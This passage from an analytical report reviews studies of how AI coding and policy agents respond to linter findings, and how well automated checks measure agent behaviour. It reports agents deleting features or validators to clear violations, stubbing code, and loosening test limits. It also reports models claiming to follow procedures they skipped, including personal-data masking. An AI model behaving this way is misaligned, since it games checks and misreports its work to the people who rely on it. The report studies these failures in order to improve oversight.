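| Large | Repaired | 45% | 85% | 93% |
| Large | Feature removed | 44 runs | 17 runs | 0 runs |

An agent that removes the feature eliminates the violation, so this isn't a cosmetic fix in the usual sense, but it also removes what the developer wanted. Similarly, a policy author who deletes a vague sentence about refunds can lose the only restriction on them. The large model removed features most often when working alone. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more likely to take drastic action, but did not test this.

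Checking only whether the violation is gone would hide all of this. By that measure, the large model succeeded in 80% of its runs alone and the medium model in 72%, although they repaired almost the same number.

The findings helped mainly by telling agents about rules they could not see in the code. When a problem was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the models working alone fixed it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the problem was a violation of the project's architecture rules, they fixed it in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. Adding findings and the deletion check raised that to between 35 and 45, before Wynter tested whether the repairs compiled. Review comments from GitHub Copilot, which had no custom instructions about the projects' rules, did not significantly change the repair rate. Knowing the rules also mattered more than model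 size. The medium model with CodeAssure made repairs in twice as many runs as the large model alone, and cost $0.17 per change instead of $0.91.

When agents received findings without the deletion check, they removed the feature in a smaller share of the runs where they eliminated the violations. That share fell from 27% to 18% for the small model, from 34% to 24% for the medium one and from 44% to 14% for the large one. The number of removals still rose from 13 to 19 for the small model and barely fell for the medium one, because agents with findings eliminated the violations in many more runs. The small model did so in 48 runs without findings and 108 with them. Adding the deletion check lowered the share of removals to 6% for the small model, 2% for the medium one and zero for the large one.

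This protection made each change 13% to 42% more expensive, partly because more runs needed a second attempt. Most of the agents that would have deleted a file rewrote it instead. Some of the large model's rewrites did not compile, so the check's effect on that model's repair rate was only 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effects on the small and medium models, 15 and 21 points, were statistically significant.

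Agents working alone also changed code that had nothing wrong with it. On the five correct changes, the small model edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and the medium model in all 25. The large model edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other 5. When agents instead had to fix the findings CodeAssure listed, the list was empty and they left the code alone every time. The instructions probably explain part of this difference, since an agent told to "fix any problems" may assume there are some.

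### What the deletion check missed

Nine runs with the deletion check on still ended without the feature. In six of them, CodeAssure reported the deletion, but the agent did not restore the file. In two, CodeAssure failed to report the deletion, and Wynter has not yet established why. In the last, the small model kept the file but emptied it, and the check did not cover emptied files.

Agents also removed behaviour from files that otherwise stayed intact. Wynter inspected the edits in every apparent repair and found 21 cases in Python, 8 of them with the deletion check on. They all involved a rule that schema files, which describe the data a program accepts, must not import anything from the service code that does the program's work. An invented edit of this type:

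```diff
-from services.accounts import is_blocked
-
 class NewUser(Schema):
     email: str
-
-    @validator("email")
-    def reject_blocked(cls, value):
-        if is_blocked(value):
-            raise ValueError("blocked address")
-        return value
```

The forbidden import is gone, the file still exists and the program compiles, but the program now accepts blocked addresses. A substantive fix would move the blocked-address test into the service code. Wynter recommends extending the deletion check to functions and validators like this one. That would catch this edit, though an agent could still keep the function's name and remove its contents. Four of the apparent repairs in other languages were already stubs, placeholders that do no real work.

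The same thing could easily happen in a policy. Suppose a linter reports that `docs/fraud.md` does not exist, and the agent responds like this:

```diff
 ## Refunds
-Before refunding more than $500, follow the steps in docs/fraud.md.
 Refund the original payment method.
```

The file and its "Refunds" section are both still there, so a check for deleted files or headings would pass, even though large refunds no longer need a fraud check.

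An incomplete finding caused a different failure. One change added a required argument to a shared function, which broke four existing calls, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs with the deletion check on, the small model corrected that call and stopped. CodeAssure then had nothing left to report, so each run ended with three calls still broken. Working alone, the same model had repaired the problem in all five runs. The larger models gave the argument a default value, which fixed all four calls at once. Wynter's company has since changed CodeAssure to report all four.

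Nobody intended this cosmetic fix, and the finding seems to have caused it by narrowing the agent's attention to one line. A policy linter that reports only the first of several contradictions could have the same effect. Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related problems beyond the findings. That might help, but the agents that edited correct code were the ones told broadly to look for problems.

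### How much weight the experiment can bear

The comparison between agents with and without findings favours CodeAssure because the agents had different instructions, only those with findings could make a second attempt, and CodeAssure's configuration included the types of rule that Wynter planted. This configuration explains why CodeAssure detected at least part of each of the 31 violations, while nine free tools without project-specific rules detected 8 between them. A real project's list of rules would probably be less complete. The result is good evidence that agents repair violations better when they are told the rule, but weaker evidence that CodeAssure is better than a competitor with the same rules.

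The test of the deletion check is more convincing, because the instructions, the number of attempts and the other findings stayed the same. But its result suits the company, and the team that built the checker also built the software that scored the runs. Wynter has published the outcome of every run but releases the edits only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can check the statistics more easily than the scoring. The agents also had no compiler, which probably made their repairs worse than in ordinary use, and no one ran the projects' tests on the edited code.

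### Deciding whether a warning is real

Agents in the findings set-ups had instructions to fix whatever CodeAssure reported. *CodeCureAgent* instead first decides whether a warning is worth fixing. One agent reads the code and the linter's documentation, then assesses whether the warning is correct, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether the code can be changed without breaking something. If it judges the warning a false positive, a second agent suppresses the warning, as human programmers often do. Otherwise the second agent rewrites the code.

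Every edit must then pass three checks. The program has to compile, the linter has to stop reporting the warning without reporting any new ones, and the project's tests have to pass. If an edit fails, the agent sees the error and tries again.

The researchers ran the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The system classified 304 of the warnings as false positives, and 968 of its edits passed the three checks. The average cost was about three cents per warning. One of the researchers then inspected 291 results by hand, one for each linter rule in the sample, and judged 251 (86.3%) to be correct.

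Most of the errors came from misjudging whether a warning was real. The 291 results included 100 suppressions, 19 of which hid a real problem. The three checks could not have caught these, because a suppression clears the warning without changing the program. The checks could not show whether code needed rewriting, but they were fairly reliable for judging rewritten code. When the system correctly decided that a warning was real and its edit passed the checks, the edit was wrong in only 8 of 178 cases.

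For those rewrites, the checks made a large difference. The researchers looked at what would have happened if they had accepted the system's edits with fewer checks:

| Checks applied | Edits that would pass all three | Bad edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Compile, linter and tests | 968 | none, by definition |
| Compile and linter | 961 | 9 |
| Compile only | 861 | 123 |
| None | 751 | 249 |

Rerunning the linter caught far more bad edits than running the tests did, partly because the tests ran last and partly because an edit counted as bad if it left the warning in place or caused another. The table doesn't show how many harmful edits would pass all three checks.

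One of the successes shows how hard that can be to judge. A linter flagged a program for unpacking compressed files without limiting their size, which allows an attack with a "zip bomb", a small file that expands until it overwhelms the computer. The agent added limits, two tests failed because their files exceeded one of them, and the agent raised that limit until the tests passed. The new limit may still stop an attack, but the passing tests show only that it is high enough for their files.

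The system's agents also had no tool for deleting files, which was a common response in Wynter's experiment. The researchers list this as a limitation, since two of the 32 warnings that the system failed to clear required it to create, rename or delete files. When agents are clearing findings under a policy, withholding that tool might be a sensible precaution.

An agent could use this approach only on policies that allow suppressions, which many prose policies don't. Even then, somebody would have to review the suppressions separately, because automated checks can't test those decisions.

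### Compliant language without substance

Agents may also satisfy the policy itself in form only. A bank's policy might require an AI system to explain why it postponed a decision, so that a human reviewer can resolve the case. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, tested how often a model's explanations were too vague to be useful.

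The study used 300 artificial cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each had a risk score, warning flags and a measure of how complete the file was. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, had to approve the case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and give its reasons. In one set-up the model had only a written policy, while in the other, ordinary software also enforced some rules. For example, if a file was less than 15% complete, the software deferred the case and wrote the explanation from a template. It also rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, and made the model choose between several candidate decisions.

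When agents had only the written policy, 27% of their deferrals were empty by the study's measure. In one, the agent wrote that the case needed further review "due to the complexity of the situation" and that more information might help. With enforcement, the share of empty deferrals fell to 7%, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42% to 91%.

The study concludes that written policies produce "cosmetic compliance at scale". The 27% is weak evidence for this, because the model rarely deferred a case under the written policy. The reported uncertainty is about what three empty deferrals out of eleven would give. The difference between 27% and 7% was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The difference was significant when the researchers removed information from the case files (p = 0.004), but not in their two other variations.

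The improvement also came from the templates, not the model. The study automatically gave a perfect score to every deferral that the software wrote from a template. About 41% of those the model wrote under enforcement were empty. If only 7% of all deferrals were empty, the software must have written roughly four in five of them. This supports the narrower but useful conclusion that an organisation can get informative explanations for clear-cut cases by using templates instead of the model.

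The same scoring rule affects the study's stated central finding, that enforcement preserves governance quality even when decisions get worse. When files had less information, the software deferred more cases, and each of those deferrals got full marks. The quality score could therefore stay high almost regardless of how well the system handled the remaining cases.

The test for empty deferrals is also a mechanical check. It gives points for features of the text, such as a number, a reference to risk or the word "specifically", and counts a deferral as empty if it scores below 0.3 for either specificity or explanation. The vague deferral above scored 0.25 for specificity and 0.45 for explanation. Under the published rules, adding the word "specifically" anywhere in it would raise its specificity score to 0.35, so it would no longer count as empty. The test could miss empty deferrals that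 contain the right words and wrongly count others that lack them, so the true rate may be higher or lower than 27%.

Two further claims go beyond the results. The researchers say that each of their four enforcement mechanisms is necessary. They expected that letting the model generate its own candidate decisions would make it easier to sway by rewording a case, but the model then changed its decision slightly less often (24% of cases instead of 26%). They also attribute the overall improvement to having software make the clear-cut decisions instead of the model. But the software decided only 33% of the cases, so this could raise accuracy from 42% to at most 75%, even if the model had previously got all of those cases wrong. The rest of the rise to 91% must have another cause, perhaps the choice between candidates.

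### Agreeing to a procedure and not following it

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) examined rules about how to do a task, such as reading files one at a time. An agent can break such a rule and still produce a normal-looking answer, so Shin compared what models wrote with the log of the tools they used in 2,031 sessions.

In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either open them individually or process them all with one batch command. By default, no model opened the files individually in any of the 60 sessions, although in more than 90% of the sessions the model claimed in its reply to follow the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions.

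These figures don't clearly show that the models disobeyed an instruction. Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", and a batch command is a reasonable way to do that. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually, while Llama 3.3 opened 10% and GPT-4o opened none. Those last two results are much better evidence of a model ignoring an instruction than the paper's headline figure of 0%. Mentioning a deadline the next day also raised the rate, to 100% for three models, although a deadline would seem to be a reason to save time.

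Compliance also varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Compare three sources individually before reaching a verdict | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The result for personal data is probably the most worrying. The models skipped a step meant to protect people, and they weren't just choosing a faster tool, because that task had no batch command. Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards models for text people like, since people can see a recorded reason but not a skipped step. That explanation fits the table, but the experiments didn't compare models trained with different rewards, so they can't show that this is the cause.

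Shin also offers mathematical arguments that the gap is "structurally inevitable" and that nobody can detect it from text alone. For the first claim, Shin assumes that training rewards only text, then asserts, without deriving it, that models will claim to comply while their actions favour shortcuts. For the second, Shin considers only the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict and assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text, from which it follows almost immediately that the text can't reveal it. Real text may still give useful clues about the rest of the model's behaviour.

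Shin's own data suggest that it does. Language models that saw only the text classified between 40% and 53% of sessions correctly on average, while random guessing among the three categories would get about 33%. Nine people did worse, and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Guessing would probably have got a few right, so the raters may have shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like.

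The behaviour was also not hard to change. After a single correction during the session, the model followed the procedure in 30 out of 30 cases, and removing the batch command raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The study does establish that a model can falsely state that it followed a procedure, and that a log of its actions can expose this.

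Some findings flag policies that nobody has reviewed recently. Suppose someone tells an agent to reread 40 of these policies and update the review date in each. The agent could change all 40 dates with one command, without reading the policies, and report that it had reviewed every file. The linter would pass them, and the report would look the same as if the agent had done the review. The log would show whether the agent had opened the files, but not whether it had compared them with what the organisation's agents now do.

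## Whether policies that pass checks make agents behave better

A checker's score is valid only if it predicts how an agent will behave. Agents with high-scoring policies might behave better than agents with low-scoring ones, or an agent might behave better after its author edits the policy to raise the score. The first can be true without the second if a high score is only a sign of a careful team, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. Some of the evidence is direct because it comes from the instruction files that coding agents read. The rest concerns skills, a benchmark's policies and a pair of company AI systems, so it applies mostly by analogy.

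### Scores and measured benefit

The largest comparison is NVIDIA's *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), which scored 145 skills with about fifty fixed rules. Much like a policy linter's, the rules look for required fields, sections such as "Limitations", and words about errors. Of the skills, 94.5% reached the default pass mark of 70 out of 100. A language model that graded the same skills on qualities such as clarity passed 86.2%, but its scores had little relation to those from the rules. For example, "handle errors appropriately" satisfies the fixed rule because it contains the right words, but fails the model's test because it doesn't tell the agent what to do.

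The researchers then ran agents on tasks with and without each skill and averaged the difference over six measures, including accuracy and whether the agent followed the expected steps. For the 62 skills with both kinds of result, the rank correlation between the rule-based score and the measured benefit was −0.02, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for the language model's scores was −0.03.

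With only 62 skills, the true correlation for the rules could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.23, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. The scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of only 4.9 points, which limits how much they can predict.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger relationship in *SkillEval*, with correlations of about 0.78 between a skill's scores and the improvement in an agent's success rate. The scores are based on a language model's internal state as it reads a document. They calculated the average difference in that state between good and bad documents, then scored new documents by how far their states lay in the direction of that difference.

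The choice of documents probably explains much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues deliberately included bad skills, some of which they made by replacing a skill's instructions with those of a different skill. A low score for such a document correctly predicts that it won't help. NVIDIA's skills came from real repositories and catalogues, and the differences between them were subtler. A check may therefore be able to detect broken files but not to rank ordinary ones.

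Han and colleagues also had a language model revise weak skills. The agent's average result on the benchmark tasks was 18.6% with the original skills, 38.3% with skills revised without the document scores, and 48.1% with skills revised using them. Using the scores added 9.8 points, about half as much as revision alone added. This is good evidence that a document score can guide real improvement, although the model revising the skills faced no deadline and no reward for passing.

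Raising a skill's score may also fail to improve how agents perform. In a preliminary test on one repository, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (*Skill Issue*, 2026) used software to rewrite a skill repeatedly to maximise various scores. One score, which rewarded completeness and a practical tone, rose from 0.30 to 0.39. Agents given the resulting file solved one of six tasks, while agents given the short, generic checklist that the software started from solved two. Another score, which counted verifiable facts about the repository, rose from 0.18 to 0.49, but agents given that file ran out of turns without changing any code. The published results still list two tasks as solved by these agents, which suggests that the tests for those tasks passed without any changes. A difference of one task is therefore weak evidence that the first file did harm, but neither file seems to have helped.

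### One repository with scores of 66 and 95

In 2026, a developer named Shoffner tested a score more directly (*I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, wshoffner.dev). Shoffner built a scanner that runs 24 checks on how easily a coding agent can understand a repository. One copy of a project scored 66 out of 100. A second copy, with the same code plus three new files (AGENTS.md, ARCHITECTURE.md and CODEOWNERS), scored 95.

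Claude Code then answered questions about the two copies in 52 runs. Shoffner recorded the cost of each run and the number of new tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, that the agent read:

| Task | Runs | Cost (score 66) | Cost (score 95) | New tokens (score 66) | New tokens (score 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a function | 12 | $0.137 | $0.133 | 7,579 | 8,108 |
| Trace a path through the code | 10 | $0.168 | $0.145 | 9,387 | 5,444 |
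| Same task, shorter AGENTS.md | 10 | $0.148 | $0.164 | 4,620 | 8,200 |
| Files read over a network | 10 | $0.167 | $0.194 | 5,377 | 8,833 |
| Same, with a pointer to AGENTS.md | 10 | $0.159 | $0.207 | 5,115 | 8,919 |

The 42% drop in tokens in the second row does not establish a saving, though Shoffner at first believed it did. Over all ten runs of that task on the lower-scoring copy, the number of new tokens ranged from 2,554 to 15,417, so 5,444 was unremarkable. Much of the variation depended on whether the agent read one 713-line file in full or searched for the part it needed. The last row is also misleading, because the higher-scoring copy cost 30% more even though the server logs showed that the agent had not opened any of the added files.

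The agent answered correctly in all 52 runs, so better files could not have improved its accuracy. The trial covered only one project and one model, and its questions were about code rather than what an agent is allowed to do. The extra 29 points may still have helped, but any saving was too small or irregular to detect in so few runs.

Records of individual runs show that the agent looked for AGENTS.md by name but read only the first 60 of its 142 lines. It therefore missed the part most relevant to the question, which explained how a request moves through the program. It never opened ARCHITECTURE.md when working on local files. A policy could fail in the same way if an important rule were on line 100 of a file that the agent had to open itself.

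### Following a file without benefiting from it

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 harder tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. The agents solved an average of 59.6% of the tasks with no file, 62.0% with the developers' file and 57.8% with a file generated by a language model. Neither difference from having no file was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that instruction files reduce success, although some later papers cite it as showing that. The files did raise costs, by 23% on average for the generated files and by up to 19% for the developers' files.

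The files did influence the agents' behavior. For example, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not.

An agent can follow an instruction file without benefiting from it, because it could have found the same information elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. Instructions can also create work that doesn't affect the result. Agents with files ran more tests and read more code. Removing the testing instructions from the generated files cut one agent's costs by 21% without significantly changing its success rate.

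A file may also have a benefit that the study didn't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests, and code can pass whether or not the agent used the team's preferred tools. This limitation matters even more for policies that restrict agents. A rule requiring approval for large refunds is meant to prevent unapproved ones, and if it works, the agent may complete fewer refunds. To judge such a rule, researchers would have to count forbidden actions.

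The evidence on success is also mixed. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), other evaluations have found that instruction files improve success, reduce running time or make no measurable difference to correctness.

The smells that dos Santos and colleagues looked for included overlong files and contradictory instructions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether these faults stop an agent from following an instruction. McMillan instructed Claude Code to begin each function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did unprompted. The file ranged from 25 to 500 lines, and in some sessions a second file contained a contradictory rule.

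Across 1,650 sessions, neither lengthening the file nor adding a second file that contradicted it had a detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment. The results were 10 to 20 times as likely if length and contradiction had no effect as if they had one. However, the instruction was very simple, and a long file might interfere more with a complicated one. A linter would still be right to report the contradiction, because the second file banned comments inside functions, so the agent broke that rule whenever it obeyed the first.

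### Policies with more than one reasonable reading

Sometimes an agent appears to break a policy that gives no clear answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) looked for such cases in τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents act as customer service staff for an airline and a shop. Each business has a written policy, and the benchmark scores each task against one expected set of actions.

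Cao first examined the policies clause by clause, with help from AI, checking whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, fitted with the other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. Cao found 17 points where a competent agent could justify more than one action, and called these loopholes. Fifteen were in the airline's policy. Cao then examined the failed runs, and counted a loophole as affecting a task if the agent had relied on an unclear clause and a competent person could have made the same decision. Five loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and none affected the shop's 114 tasks.

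One of the five is about compensation for delays. The policy allows a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which may or may not mean that the customer must change or cancel to get one. In one task, the correct outcome in the benchmark was a $150 certificate and no change. GPT-5 read the change as a requirement, so in one run it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150, and the run scored zero because of the change.

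Another loophole involves basic economy, the airline's most restricted fare. Customers can't change their flights on this fare, but they can upgrade to a better cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether they can change their flights after upgrading. To pass the benchmark, the agent had to allow this in one task and refuse it in another.

These ambiguities explain only a minority of the agents' apparent errors. Three models attempted each airline task four times, and the published success rates imply that about 305 of the 600 runs failed. Of these failures, 53 were on the seven affected tasks, and Cao's case studies give other causes, such as repeated tool errors, for at least ten of the 53. The ambiguities can therefore account for at most 43 failures, or 14% of the total. The true share may be lower, because if the agents had failed the seven tasks as often as the others, they would still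 have had about 41 failures on them, 12 fewer than they did.

Cao's judgement of what counts as a reasonable reading is subjective, but it has some support from the benchmark's maintainers, who separately revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. Cao calculates that an overlap this large would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because tasks that agents often fail would draw anyone's attention.

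The maintainers changed the tasks but not the policy. In one revised task the customer asks to upgrade and then change flights, and in another the customer refuses any upgrade. Both tasks now have a clear answer, but the next customer who asks about upgrading could still get either answer. This is a reasonable way to repair a benchmark, but a company that rewrote a test because its own policy had failed it would be making a cosmetic fix.

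Nobody seems to have run a policy linter on the airline's policy, but it would probably miss the five loopholes that affected the seven tasks. Those loopholes come from the way clauses combine or from situations the policy doesn't mention, so there is no suspicious word or missing heading to find. A search for undefined terms might flag "business flight", which could mean a flight booked in business class or one upgraded to it, but that loophole affected none of the tasks. A contradiction check might flag the two rules about basic economy, though they don't strictly conflict. A solver like Amazon's, which analyses one request at a time, would find nothing wrong with an upgrade followed by a change of flight if the rules permitted each step. A language model given Cao's four questions might find more, but Cao used AI only to suggest candidates for a person to review.

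The shop's policy also had two loopholes, but they did no harm because the shop's software refused any second change to an order, no matter how the agent interpreted the policy. A checker that examines only the policy's text would not detect this safeguard.

### Agreement with expert auditors

Automated checks look better when the standard is a human audit. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. They applied these to two systems that companies were already using, an advisory chatbot and a marketing text generator, and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers.

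The automated checks reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. For the chatbot, they cut the work from 72 hours to 18, of which people spent 14 reviewing the failures the software flagged. One check showed that the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection without reassessing the risks. Over three rebuilds, the chatbot's rate of invented answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, so it could easily have missed this for weeks, whereas software can compare the documents after every change.

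This is good evidence that automation can save auditors time. It is weaker evidence of safety, partly because there were only 12 findings. If the findings were independent, a set of checks that missed 22% of what auditors find would still catch all 12 about once in 20 attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). More importantly, both systems failed, so the comparison can't show how safe a system is when it passes. The auditors' findings are also an indirect measure of harm, and the study didn't test whether the chatbot gave better advice after the company addressed those findings.

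Companies can also influence some of the pass marks. For resistance to attacks, the required score is:

```
required score = the higher of (minimum standard) and (claimed score − tolerance)
```

Suppose the minimum standard is 80% and the tolerance is 3 points. A company that claims its system resists 95% of attacks must reach 92%, but one that claims 85% must reach only 82%. The software records these numbers so that an assessor can challenge them, but it will pass the system either way. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies only that a system met the software's criteria at the thresholds it was given.

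Checks can also improve an agent's behaviour by examining its work instead of its policy. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules under these checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. Wynter's coding agents likewise repaired more violations when a checker pointed them out, which a linter that reads only the policy cannot do.

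### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, observed people revising an agent policy in response to a checker's findings. The closest is *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (2026), in which 11 people accepted, rejected or modified a linter's suggested fixes to README files, the introductory documents of software projects. It explored their views of the tool and did not test an agent. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a research team rewrote an agent's instructions, but did so because participants had found the agent repetitive. The participants also changed between the two versions, so the new instructions may not be why the agent behaved differently.

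Researchers could begin without recruiting human authors. They could take 30 policies with known faults and write two new versions of each, one with substantive fixes and one with cosmetic fixes, both of which pass the checker. The same agent would then work under the original and both new versions. If it behaved better only with the substantive fixes, the checker would be failing to distinguish fixes that improve behavior from fixes that don't. If it behaved equally well under all three, the faults would have had little effect on that agent.

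The main experiment would give people who write agent policies the same faulty drafts and the same amount of time, and assign them at random to three groups:

- **No findings:** authors revise the drafts without a checker.
- **Findings:** authors see the checker's findings but can submit a policy that fails.
- **Gate:** authors see the findings and can submit a policy only if it passes.

The drafts should contain some faults that the checker detects and some that it misses, to test whether its findings distract policy writers from other problems. They should also contain some sound passages that the checker wrongly flags, to test whether writers damage good rules to get a pass.

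| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Score | Run the checker on each submitted policy |
| Type of fix | Two raters, who don't know the author's group, classify each edit as substantive or cosmetic |
| Agent's conduct | Run an agent in situations the authors have not seen, and count forbidden actions and needless refusals |
| Cost | Record the author's time and the agent's spending |

A test of a refund policy might include a customer who wants $450 sent to a new card, a request the agent should refer to a manager, and an ordinary $30 refund, which the agent should make itself. Counting only forbidden actions would favour a policy that banned all refunds. Raters are needed because an agent can succeed despite incomplete instructions, as *SkillCT* (2026) points out about skills.

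The experiment would need a fair number of authors. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of substantive fixes from 70% to 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of findings they need in each group is roughly:

```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90
```

This assumes that the fixes are independent, but one person's fixes tend to be alike. If each author deals with six findings and the correlation between them is 0.3, the researchers need 2.5 times as many findings (1 + 5 × 0.3). Each group then needs about 225 findings, or 38 authors, for a total of 114 authors.

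A large company could run a version of this while introducing a checker, by choosing at random which teams get the gate first. This would give a more reliable answer than comparing edits from before and after a switch from warnings to blocking, because authors might also improve with practice. That comparison would be easy, though, in a rollout like Microsoft's, which starts with warnings only.

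## Checks that test what a policy does

A meaningless condition or a paragraph of filler can pass a check that inspects only the policy's text. Such edits are less likely to pass a check that runs the policy, damages it on purpose, or compares it with records of what the agent did. Some of the evidence for these methods is direct, because Amazon's and Microsoft's tools test rules for AI agents. Other methods come from cloud access control, contract review, and hardware and software verification, so they apply by analogy. The documentation describes what the tools compute, but not whether they change how policy authors respond to findings.

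| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request replay | Recorded requests, old rules and new rules | The requests whose decision changes | Keeping detailed logs |
| Version comparison | Old and new rules in a language that a solver can analyse | Whether the new version allows more, less or the same | Writing the rules in that language |
| Clause removal | A policy, a copy without one clause, and test scenarios | The difference in the agent's behaviour | Hundreds of agent runs |
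| Vacuity detection | A rule of the form "if X then Y", with a log or a solver | Whether X ever happens | Very little |
| Mutation testing | A sound policy and its tests | The share of planted faults that the tests catch | One round of tests per fault |

### Replaying recorded requests

The simplest way to see what an edit does is to apply it to requests that the organisation has already received. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that does this for rules about who can use a company's cloud resources:

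1. Retrieve the access attempts from the last 90 days.
2. Evaluate each attempt again under the current policy.
3. Evaluate each attempt under the proposed policy.
4. Report the attempts whose results differ.

The second step is needed because someone may have changed the policy during the 90 days. Comparing the proposed policy with the original decisions in the log would then mix the effects of that change with those of the proposed one.

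Google's simulator could not test most agent rules because it doesn't support conditions. It also fails if the log has more than 5,000 entries. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a library, made for agents, that replays recorded tool calls through a policy and reports each decision.

Replay is well suited to the discount rule whose only condition is a quantity above zero, which no longer counts as always allowing the action. Suppose a shop's log contains 1,000 discount requests, all of which the old rule allowed. The figures are invented:

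| New rule | Requests allowed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity above 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Quantity above 1 | 940 | 60 |
| Platinum customers ordering at least 50 units, with no limited editions or seasonal specials | 140 | 860 |

The zero means that the new condition blocks no real order. But if a check requires at least one changed decision, an author could pass it by writing "above 1". That would refuse 60 single-item orders but still give a bulk discount to anyone who buys two. Someone has to look at which decisions changed as well as how many.

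AgentCore's log-only mode provides a similar count for live requests. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a good sign, because enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But when an author has added a restriction to clear a finding, a zero count is a reason to suspect that the restriction does nothing useful. It isn't proof, since a sensible rule against refunds above $10,000 would also block nothing until an agent tried to make one.

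Replay can miss the effects of loosening a policy. According to AWS, AgentCore hides a tool from the agent if the current rules would always refuse it. The log will then contain no attempts to use that tool, so a replay will show no newly allowed calls even if the new policy lets the agent use it freely. Replay also assumes that the agent would have made the same requests under the new policy. If the new policy refuses a $450 refund, the agent might try three $150 refunds instead, and those requests wouldn't be in the old log.

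### Comparing two versions logically

A solver doesn't depend on the log, because it considers every request that the rules could receive. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition. In shortened form:

```diff
 permit ApplyBulkDiscount
   when   orderQuantity >= 50
-  unless productTypes contains "limited_edition"
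+  unless productTypes contains "limited_edition" and orderQuantity > 200
```

The added condition narrows the exception, so the new version allows the discount on more orders than before, even though it has more conditions and looks stricter. The exception used to block the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units. It now requires more than 200 units, so the customer gets the discount.

To find such orders, the solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. The formula simplifies to:

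```
orderQuantity >= 50  and  limited edition  and  orderQuantity <= 200
```

Any order of 50 to 200 limited-edition units is a solution. The solver then looks for a request that only the old version allows, and finds none. Together, the two searches place the edit in one of the four categories that AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists:

| Does the new version allow anything the old one refused? | Does it refuse anything the old one allowed? | Result |
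|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

The tool reports a result for each action. In this example, the new policy is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds, whose rule nobody edited. The comparison can also catch accidental restrictions. In another AWS example, a photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three short ones that seem equivalent. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because a ban on opening private files now applies to the files' owners too.

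An equivalence check can expose a cosmetic fix. Suppose a Cedar rule gives an agent access to every tool, and the author replaces it with a rule that lists all four tools in the system. The solver should report that the two versions are equivalent for each tool, which proves that the edit changed none of the decisions the agent can currently receive.

The analysis takes little time. In Torlak's tests, generating a query took less than 20 milliseconds, not counting the time to solve it. Preparing for the analysis takes more work. Because a solver can't compare two paragraphs of prose in this way, the organisation needs its rules in Cedar, with a description of every tool's inputs.

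The discount rule that requires a quantity above zero would pass a check that tests only whether the rule has become stricter. Orders for zero or fewer units are possible in principle, so the solver would report the new version as less permissive. Using both methods exposes the problem, because the rule is logically stricter but changes none of the 1,000 recorded decisions. A person still has to interpret the result, because requiring refunds to be above zero is a substantive fix but would give the same pair of results if no agent had ever attempted a negative refund.

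### Removing a clause

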